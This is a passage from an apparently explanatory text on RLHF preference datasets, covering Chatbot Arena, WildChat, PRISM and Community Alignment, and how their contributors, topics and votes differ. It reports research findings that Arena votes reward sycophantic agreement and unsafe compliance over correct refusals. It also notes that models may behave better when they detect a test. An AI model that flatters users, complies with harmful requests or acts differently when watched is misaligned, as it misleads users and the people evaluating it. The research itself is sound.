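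Selecting data to raise benchmark scores can shift a dataset towards whatever the benchmarks measure. UltraMix has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, and models trained on it scored higher on average, with Llama reaching 56.0% instead of 54.0%. Coding makes up 21% of UltraMix, compared with 12% of TuluDPO, while the combined share of planning, brainstorming, editing and role play fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.4%. This shift makes sense if the benchmarks represent what users need, but two of the 14 benchmarks test coding and none tests editing a letter or planning a trip.

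A better test would train the same model on two datasets of equal size that differ only in their share of non-English or safety prompts, then compare the resulting models in several languages and on harmful requests. The published labels make such datasets fairly easy to build. The Tulu team already included a safety score in some of its comparisons, so the safety part of the test would need nothing new.

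### Why models replaced human judges

Models judged most of this data, partly because human judgements are expensive. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, describes a contract for about $500,000 as small. The data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks, and much of the early material may be unusable. Contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which helps explain why so little human preference data is public, even when developers want to be open. Many new teams therefore replace human preferences entirely with judgements from models.

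Another reason to use model judgements is that the results look good. *Tulu 3* took the prompts from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and a third preference dataset, MultiPref, and generated new answers and GPT-4o judgements for them. Models trained on the new versions were better than models trained on the originals. But *Tulu 3* changed the answers and the judge at the same time, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o judges better than people do. The new answers came from a more recent pool of models, which could account for the whole improvement.

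The Tulu team separately tested the choice of model judge. Five judges from OpenAI and Meta rated the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and models trained on their ratings had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. The team chose GPT-4o largely because it was convenient and cheap. The comparison included no human judges. It could also easily miss a blind spot that all five judges share, such as a poor sense of what is polite in another culture.

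HelpSteer2's weak results are not good evidence against human judgement either. Training on it raised Llama's average score only from 50.1% to 50.4%. Djuhera and colleagues created the pairs themselves by averaging people's ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If all five ratings counted equally, an answer could be preferred for being longer and more complicated. The dataset is also much smaller than the others, and many of its paired answers are nearly identical.

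Nvidia tried to make human-judged data broader with its more recent HelpSteer3-Preference. The dataset has about 40,000 pairs, nearly four times the number of prompts in HelpSteer2, and covers 13 natural languages. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama on the single-turn version and got average scores of 63.5% and 39.2% on two groups of benchmarks, compared with 63.0% and 37.6% for HelpSteer2 and 66.3% and 40.7% for TuluDPO. The training settings differed, so small gaps mean little. More importantly, these are the same benchmarks as before, so they don't measure the benefit of the additional languages, and the single-turn version leaves out the dataset's longer conversations.

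Datasets of this size still rarely rely on human judgements. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and model judgements behind the latest models. For open models, no release of human preferences is fully documented, which suggests that most of the public training data reflects the judgement of a few models, many of them from OpenAI. People now contribute more by writing prompts and working on the hardest tasks. Since prompts determine which topics a model trains on, the people who write them may influence coverage more than the judges do.

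## Data from volunteers and real users

Developers can get some human judgements without paying for them. In July 2023 LMSYS, the research group behind the website Chatbot Arena, published 33,000 conversations in which visitors had voted on two models' answers. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) compares this with an outside estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on non-public preference data for its Llama 2 models. Three other well-known datasets also rely on unpaid contributors. Volunteers wrote and ranked the answers in OpenAssistant, while LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are logs of what people typed into free chatbots.

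Most of these volunteers and users chose their own topics, so their prompts should resemble real use more closely than a red team's do. However, nobody selected the participants, so each dataset covers the interests of whoever took part.

### Volunteers and voters

The German non-profit LAION started OpenAssistant in 2022. According to Ziems and colleagues, more than 13,000 volunteers contributed in 35 languages, and about half of the data was in English. People wrote the answers as well as the prompts, so unlike in HH-RLHF, the quality of the answers did not depend on an early model. A volunteer could write a kind, well-informed reply to a suicidal user even if no model of the time would have produced one.

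In the project's survey of its volunteers, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which infers gender from first names, reports that ChatGPT users with typically feminine names reached rough parity in 2025 and that their share grew further in early 2026. If women make up half of users and at most 10.9% of volunteers, their coverage ratio (share in the dataset divided by share in deployment) is at most about 0.2. This compares early volunteers with much later users, and volunteers who skipped the survey may differ from those who answered. Still, a group like this probably knows more about debugging Python than about menopause or caring for an elderly parent, which would affect both the questions it asks and the answers it ranks highly.

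Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names. In its first three months it collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses, a rough measure of how many people voted. It later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

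The workers who labeled HH-RLHF had no "both bad" option. A "both bad" vote gives DPO no preferred answer to learn from, but it keeps a bad answer from being recorded as a good one.

In July 2025 the site released about 140,000 votes collected since mid-April. Visitors can now continue a conversation after voting, and the site then picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the history (LMArena, 2025). Longer conversations therefore build on answers that a person liked, whereas in the HH-RLHF harmlessness data they built on the more harmful ones. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session, and one session had 118 votes. Visitors can also exchange several messages before their first vote, so the share of multi-turn items may be higher than 30%.

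The release also shows that a change in labelling method can easily be mistaken for a change in what users ask. The share of prompts labelled "instruction following" dropped sharply, largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter labelling model.

### Why a tenth of the Arena votes are in Polish

In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) used the 140,000-vote release to train multilingual reward models. They report that it includes 126 languages, with English at 52%, Polish at 10%, Russian at 7% and Chinese at 5%. The other 122 languages together make up about 26%.

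Polish has roughly 40 million speakers and Chinese more than a billion, yet Polish has twice as many votes on Arena. Arena doesn't recruit people to match any population. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes, voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so the language shares depend on who has heard of the site, can reach it and finds it useful. One popular video about the site in Poland could affect the shares more than the number of people who speak each language. The shares are a poor guide to how many people use chatbots in each language, or to where models most need better data.

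The count of 126 languages also overstates the coverage, because a language with a single conversation counts as much as English. Anugraha and colleagues kept 20,440 of the Arena examples for their final training set. Only 33 of these were in the 21 least-resourced languages represented, and one more was in Klingon. The full release must contain more, since the team had already removed examples that were too easy or that its teacher model got wrong.

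The French government decided to collect its own French-language prompts and votes through an arena described in *compar:IA* (2026). The paper gives two reasons: participation in existing arenas is heavily concentrated in English, and their operators typically release only part of the data they collect.

### Conversations without votes

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from Chatbot Arena and a demonstration page for Vicuna, an early open model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that the conversations came from up to 210,000 IP addresses. People used the demonstration between April and August 2023. According to *RAW* (2026), they chose a model from a list and could adjust settings that control how random its answers are. This interface probably attracted people who wanted to try out models, along with some who just needed an answer.

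The release gives the language and number of turns for each conversation, but not the date or any user identifier. Outsiders cannot tell whether a thousand similar prompts came from a thousand people or from one, so they cannot calculate the effective number of contributors, as they can for Anthropic's red-team attacks.

For WildChat, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 1,039,785 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, of which 478,498 (46%) were in English. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) counts 68 languages. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025. Each record has a time and a scrambled IP address, so researchers can group conversations that probably came from the same person.

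Nobody knows much about who WildChat's users were. They needed no account and did not face ChatGPT's usual limits on use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have drawn people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model with explicit or prohibited content. It also cites evidence that heavy users dominate the dataset, but still describes WildChat as probably the best public dataset of its kind.

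Some of the conversations came from programs rather than people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later data, caused by many prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. To avoid most of this traffic, the researchers used only conversations from before September 2024.

Conversation length varies with the subject. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) analysed 37,845 WildChat conversations whose metadata placed them in Australia. Conversations about tutoring, and those about health, fitness and self-care, averaged 3.1 turns, while those about relationships and personal reflection averaged 3.0 and those about translation 1.4. A single-turn dataset may therefore represent translation fairly well but miss much of what happens when someone asks for personal advice.

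WildChat's users did not rate the answers, and the LMSYS-Chat-1M release has no votes either. Developers can take prompts from these logs, as the Tulu team did with WildChat, but they need to get preference data elsewhere.

### Which harmful requests appear in the logs

*WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports results from two automatic classifiers run on every message. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but both flagged only 3.73%. At least one tool therefore flagged about 10.4% of user messages, and both tools flagged only 36% of those. Of the messages OpenAI's tool flagged, it labelled 88.5% as sexual.

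Li and colleagues found a similar concentration in LMSYS-Chat-1M when they collected prompts for their study of refusals. They identified 19,829 harmful single-turn prompts in English, and the largest categories were hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. They had to cap each category to keep these three from dominating the sample. Even with the cap, the three accounted for 44 of the 60 prompts they added to represent natural use. None of the 60 was about weapons, elections or non-violent crimes such as fraud.

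Researchers who invent harmful prompts seem much more interested in fraud and hacking than these users were. Xie and colleagues found those topics over-represented in earlier collections. Sexual content is prominent in data from both groups.

The filter probably explains part of that difference. Li and colleagues kept a prompt from the logs only if both Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged it. OpenAI's tool at that time covered sexual content, hate, harassment, self-harm and violence, but not fraud or hacking, so a polite request for a phishing email would seldom have been kept. The result is good evidence that sexual and hateful requests are common in the logs, but weak evidence that requests for help with fraud are rare.

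Logs also contain few examples of rare but serious harms. Yu and colleagues' rough estimate implies that only about 500 of WildChat's first million conversations involve self-harm, and those are spread over many languages. The largest public version may contain even fewer, because it leaves out conversations flagged as toxic (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026).

### What Arena voters reward

Even a log full of harmful requests would need good judgements about the answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding what people reward without guessing in advance. They applied it to seven datasets: Arena, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 preference data, a collection of Reddit comments, and PRISM and Community Alignment, which were both attempts to include a wider range of judges. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers,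 such as maths and coding problems.

The method first converts each answer into a list of numbers, as topic clustering does, and subtracts one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair of answers. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature tends to capture one recognisable difference, such as one answer using emojis when the other doesn't.

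A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that do not fit. Finally, they estimate how each feature is related to the choices people made:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

$z_j$ measures how much more strongly feature $j$ appears in answer A than in answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ shows how closely the feature is associated with winning, $\gamma$ does the same for length, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Including length keeps the method from attributing to a feature votes that longer answers would have won anyway.

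The features captured about two thirds of what a fine-tuned reward model could predict about people's choices. There is also some evidence that they correspond to people's actual reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the method finds correlations, so it can't prove that a feature caused anyone's choice.

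In Arena, refusals had the strongest association with win rate. Answers that refused the request had a predicted win rate 31 percentage points lower, after controlling for length. Avoiding sexual role play or descriptions lowered it by 14 points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who combines the two datasets is therefore training on contradictory preferences about refusals.

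The difference makes sense given what each group was asked to do. Anthropic's workers also made harmful requests, but their job was to point out the more harmful answer. On Arena, the person who makes the request is the only judge of the answers. Someone who asks for a racist joke and gets one has little reason to vote for the model that declined, and the people the joke is about don't get a vote. Data from real users therefore isn't automatically good safety data. The prompts may be realistic, but the votes measure whether the answer pleased the person asking.

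Some votes against refusals are surely reasonable, since models also refuse harmless requests. The refusal feature was active in 16% of Arena pairs, but a separate check by a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. The feature therefore seems to include milder forms of unhelpfulness. But when Movva and colleagues read examples in which the feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe answer that the voter had chosen.

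They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of these pairs. A small reward model trained on the original Arena data picked the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. After the swaps it reached 46.2%, with no clear loss on the rest of the benchmark. This small change produced a large gain, but the model still got most of the safety questions wrong. Relabelling also can't make the data cover harms that visitors never asked about.

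### Comparing the logs with real use

The best published accounts of what people do with chatbots come from the companies that run them. OpenAI regularly publishes the shares of ChatGPT messages by topic, using categories from a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues. According to United Nations University's summary of that study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about 29% of messages sought practical guidance, 24% were about writing, 24% sought information and only 4.2% were about computer programming.

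Ma and colleagues applied the same categories to the Australian part of WildChat, which allows rough coverage ratios:

| Category | Australian part of WildChat | ChatGPT | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% | 0.5 |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% | 1.2 |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% | 2.2 |
| Computer programming | 6.1% | 4.2% | 1.4 |

Personal advice has no row of its own. Questions about diet count as practical guidance, along with tutoring and how-to questions, while questions about a breakup count as self-expression, along with greetings and role play. Personal advice could therefore look scarce or plentiful depending on the row. Combining the two categories gives a ratio of about 0.9, which hides the difference between them.

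Whether a dataset has more or less coding than real use depends on the product it is compared with. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was moving from its chat service, Claude.ai, to automated work through its programming interface. Even so, coding was the top use of Claude in the February data behind that report, at 35%, according to The Decoder. The share of coding in the Australian conversations is about 0.2 times Claude's, compared with 1.4 times ChatGPT's. In TuluDPO, 12% of the pairs are about coding, which is about three times ChatGPT's share but only about a third of Claude's. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT is low partly because it covers consumer plans and leaves out Codex, the company's coding agent.

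The ratio for advice in TuluDPO is even less certain. Its "advice" category has a 3.1% share, which gives a ratio of 0.1 when compared with all of ChatGPT's practical guidance. But that guidance includes tutoring, which alone is about 10% of ChatGPT messages, and TuluDPO's planning and brainstorming pairs arguably belong with advice. Removing the tutoring and adding those pairs raises the ratio to about 0.4. It might rise further if the how-to questions that TuluDPO's labels probably count as information seeking could be separated out and counted as advice. Advice seems to be under-represented, but the size of the gap depends largely on how the categories are defined.

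Another difference is that OpenAI counts messages, while Ma and colleagues count conversations, which gives less weight to subjects that people discuss at length. For example, the 14.7% of conversations about practical guidance would contain about 20.5% of the messages if they averaged three turns and all others averaged two. The ratio would then rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

An average over two years can also hide large changes. Self-expression was mostly below 10% of the Australian conversations through 2023 and 2024, but reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people used ChatGPT for more purposes as they became familiar with it. Automated traffic or a few very active users might also explain the rise, since it came in the period that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* left out. The languages also look odd for Australia. Persian made up 11.3% of the conversations, and Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria,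 made up 3.1%, or nearly 1,200. Some of these users may have been abroad and connecting through Australian servers.

Language ratios are even harder to calculate. In its mid-2026 figures, OpenAI assigns each user the language of most of their messages and plots how each language's share of users has changed since July 2023. The chart shows which languages' shares are growing, but not what share of users speak Polish, so it can't be used to calculate how much Arena over-represents Polish speakers.

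Usage is also changing faster than most datasets are updated. Anthropic found that later adopters asked more personal questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. In its June 2026 report, it began publishing separate monthly figures for the programming interface and for conversations with Claude, including in its Cowork product. A single figure for coding's share of Claude use may soon mean very little.

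### How well WildChat stands in for ChatGPT

Coverage ratios can't show how much these differences matter for safety. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested this more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed the last answer from each of 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new ones. Another model counted how often the new answers contained misbehaviour such as disallowed sexual content or deception about tool use. The team then compared these rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic after each model's release.

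The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 24 or 4 in 100,000. Estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These are respectable results for conversations from 2023 and 2024, and outside researchers can use the same method without access to private logs.

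Real conversations also look less like tests to a model than invented ones do, which is an advantage because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it does with users. When asked to judge whether transcripts came from tests, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

The comparison, however, leaves out ChatGPT's business customers, the programming interface, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. It can also miss rare failures in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

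## PRISM and Community Alignment, two attempts to widen who judges

A log like WildChat contains realistic requests but little information about who made them. Two research teams instead recruited a wide range of people, asked them about themselves and linked the answers to each person's judgements. A group led from the University of Oxford built PRISM, and Meta built Community Alignment.

### How PRISM links ratings to people

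For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their use of language models and the qualities they wanted in one. They also described their own values and wrote instructions for how a model should behave. They broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should share the user's values, which had an average rating of 54 and a wide spread.

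PRISM then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the first message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers per turn. This produced 8,011 conversations, averaging 3.4 turns, and 68,371 rated answers.

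Unlike a plain choice between answers, these scores show when even the preferred answer is poor, as it often was in HH-RLHF.

Kirk and colleagues recruited panels of at least 300 people in the UK and the US, matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. The panels still differed somewhat from recent census data, and the team could correct only part of the difference. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate their regions. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the team acknowledges that the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

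### How topics and ratings differed between groups

The instructions strongly influenced what people discussed. Abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up mostly in the controversy conversations, while recipes and travel came up mostly in the unguided ones. About two thirds of the conversations had an assigned theme, so PRISM's topic shares are not an estimate of what people normally ask a chatbot.

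Topic clustering placed 70% of the opening prompts in 22 topics. The researchers then estimated how each topic was related to gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, controlling for conversation type. About 11% of the estimated relationships were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

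Still, people from different groups asked many of the same questions. In 84% of the small clusters of very similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample would be. One cluster about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious people. This overlap lets researchers compare how different people rate answers to nearly the same question.

The ratings also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than in the overall ranking of the 21 models, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because the regional samples were small. At most about 900 participants came from outside the UK and US, and Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which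 of the top ten models was best.

PRISM simulated letting small groups from its US panel choose a model, then measured how well each group's favourite suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others rated poorly. Groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole population slightly better than those picked by representative groups of 100, but suited non-white people worse, a loss that an average over the population would hide. The most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

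### When the candidate answers are too similar

A diverse panel doesn't help if none of the answers offers what people want, as in the earlier example of the tenant. This is the central argument of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Community Alignment. In its example, someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the best secular answer, and the dataset will record a preference for it.

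The Bradley–Terry model makes the problem precise. Suppose $v(y)$ measures how traditional an answer is, $w$ is how much a person values that, and $u(y)$ covers everything else they care about. Their reward for an answer is then $w\,v(y) + u(y)$, and

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(w\,[v(y_1) - v(y_2)] + u(y_1) - u(y_2)\big)$$

When the two answers are equally traditional, the term with $w$ disappears, so we can't learn $w$ from such comparisons, no matter how many we collect or how many people make them.

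To test whether this happens in practice, the team first surveyed about 15,000 people, recruited by the polling company YouGov to be nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. These people are separate from the annotators who later built the dataset. Each saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

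Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both. Some of that spread must be chance, because each person saw only about seven prompts per contrast. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone choosing at random among the three selected answers would usually average between about 0.35 and 0.65. The main analysis also left out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may overstate how poorly such answers serve people.

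The second step was to give the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all of their answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. When a model independently generated four answers to a prompt, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

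The researchers' remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In their simple version, they ask one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. Independent sampling would need about 23 answers per prompt to reach 60% for traditional answers, since each answer has about a 4% chance of being traditional if 15% of sets of four contain one. It would need even more if traditional answers are concentrated in a few prompts.

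Finally, the team tested whether the choice of candidate answers affects what a model can learn. They paired the opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one Llama model. A GPT-4o judge simulated an annotator who always prefers one value, such as tradition. The team trained two Llama models on the resulting preferences, using DPO and two other methods, and had the same judge compare them with the versions from before this training.

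With either set of independently sampled answers, including the set from 21 models, the trained models won only about half of the comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing about the value. They won roughly 70% to 90% when trained on the negatively correlated answers, which came from a single model asked to vary its answers.

This is strong evidence about candidates, because the simulated annotator was far more single-minded than any real person and still could not convey its preference. It is weaker evidence of how much real annotators would gain. The judge agreed with people's labels of which answer was closer to the value only 78% to 86% of the time. It also scored the results, so the models may partly have learned what the judge rated as traditional.

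### What Community Alignment contains

To build the dataset, Meta hired 3,603 annotators from the same five countries through a data-labelling company and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. They worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each conversation lasted two to four turns. Some began with a prompt the researchers supplied and others with the annotator's own, and the annotator wrote all the later prompts. In the first turn, three of the four answers came from negatively correlated sampling, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer.

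| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons (sets of answers judged) | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 (UK, US) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | none | 2,582 |

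Each choice among four answers yields three pairs, so the dataset could supply about 700,000 pairs for DPO. The last row may matter more than the size, because when ten people judge the same answers to the same prompt, researchers can see how opinion divides without having to search for similar prompts first, as they do with PRISM. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

### How the collection method changes the content

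PRISM's three types of conversation show fairly directly that instructions change what people write, since the same participants took part in all three. Comparing whole datasets gives broader but less direct evidence. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and kept those in which the user made a claim that a model could support or challenge. This left 10,964 examples from Community Alignment, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 18,060 from HH-RLHF. If they drew the full 50,000 from Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, such claims appear in about 22% of the former and 36% of the latter.

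A language model labelled each claim by subject and by whether it was valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It also scored how far each answer went along with the claim. The researchers report that the three datasets contain different mixes of claims, and they also found differences in which answers won. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

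| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

The fourth row has the largest contrast. Suppose a user insists that they were right to read their partner's private messages. Arena's voters tended to prefer answers that took the user's side on such claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred those that didn't. A model would therefore learn different things about when to disagree, depending on which dataset it was trained on.

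Part of the difference comes from the candidate answers. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, compared with 52% in Chatbot Arena and 40% in HH-RLHF. But ties don't explain all of the difference. Among the remaining pairs, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both older datasets and only 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently when they vote in an open contest between models than when researchers ask them to consider values. This seems plausible, but the datasets also differ in countries, languages, models and years, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

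### Safety ratings from different groups

PRISM and Community Alignment mostly concern what people like, and a wide panel may matter even more for judging what is unsafe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* at Google to study this. One part has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers across combinations of age group and ethnicity, and had each of them rate every conversation for harmful content, bias, misinformation and other problems. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The other part has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in the United States and India.

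Some groups agreed among themselves more than others did. Latino raters agreed significantly more than other groups on inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance. White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer, though there were only 13 multiracial raters. The two measures can differ because a group that calls nearly everything safe will have high raw agreement but little agreement beyond chance. One group's majority label may therefore represent its members better than another's does.

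Most safety datasets have three to five raters per item, so the result depends heavily on who they are. If 60% of a population considers a conversation unsafe, most members of a random panel of five will rate it safe about 32% of the time. With 104 raters, this would happen about 2% of the time.

The more recent *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 Americans rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. People who used social media more or had more experience of toxicity online gave higher ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. But all the demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Balancing a panel by age and gender will therefore miss most of the disagreement.

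### Is the disagreement noise?

That small percentage could mean that individuals differ in ways demographics don't capture, or that many ratings are close to arbitrary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no real opinion about, and give a different answer when asked again. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. If raters answer in these ways, recruiting a wider panel would give a developer more varied noise.

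Some of their evidence comes from PRISM. They found 44 cases in which a participant rated the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once and gave it scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot.

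These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper's estimates of how often similar items received very different scores range from 20% in the main text to 55% in an appendix. Participants also rated most answers alongside other answers, so a plain greeting may have scored lower beside a warmer one.

The most striking result uses the PluriHarms ratings. According to the main text, filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here, however, since no one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. For each rater $a$ and harm theme $t$, such as self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

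$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{the rater's scores within theme } t)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{equally many of the rater's scores, drawn at random})\big]}$$

A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to everything within a theme. The team split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five from each half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

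The PluriHarms prompts deliberately range from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90, including one from someone who wants to make a home safer, has a ratio of zero for that theme and looks consistent. Another rater, who gives the safety question 10 and a request for methods 95, has a high ratio and looks inconsistent, but has arguably read the prompts more carefully. The more "consistent" half of raters also gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Filtering by this measure may therefore favour strict raters who react to the subject over those who consider the details.

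The size of the effect is also uncertain. The appendix reports that verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the other half did. Seventeen of 150 prompts is about 11%, but the published figure is 18.6%, which fits the two counts added together. That figure could also be right if the calculation left out many prompts. Either way, it would probably be lower for an ordinary safety dataset, because PluriHarms takes 64% of its prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the panel can easily reverse a majority.

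A separate test compares how the same person rated two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points. This is better evidence of instability, but it rests on three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent. For one pair, about tampering with a nuclear reactor, the average scores were 80 and 65. Raters as a group seem to have found one wording worse, which is a problem for anyone measuring values but is not random noise.

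A person's ratings help to predict that person's other ratings, which is the best evidence that the disagreement between raters is more than noise. Li, Mire and colleagues gave 100 of a rater's scores to GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the group's average scores instead. Some of the gain may come from learning whether a rater tends to give high or low scores, which is a stable difference between people but not necessarily a difference in values.

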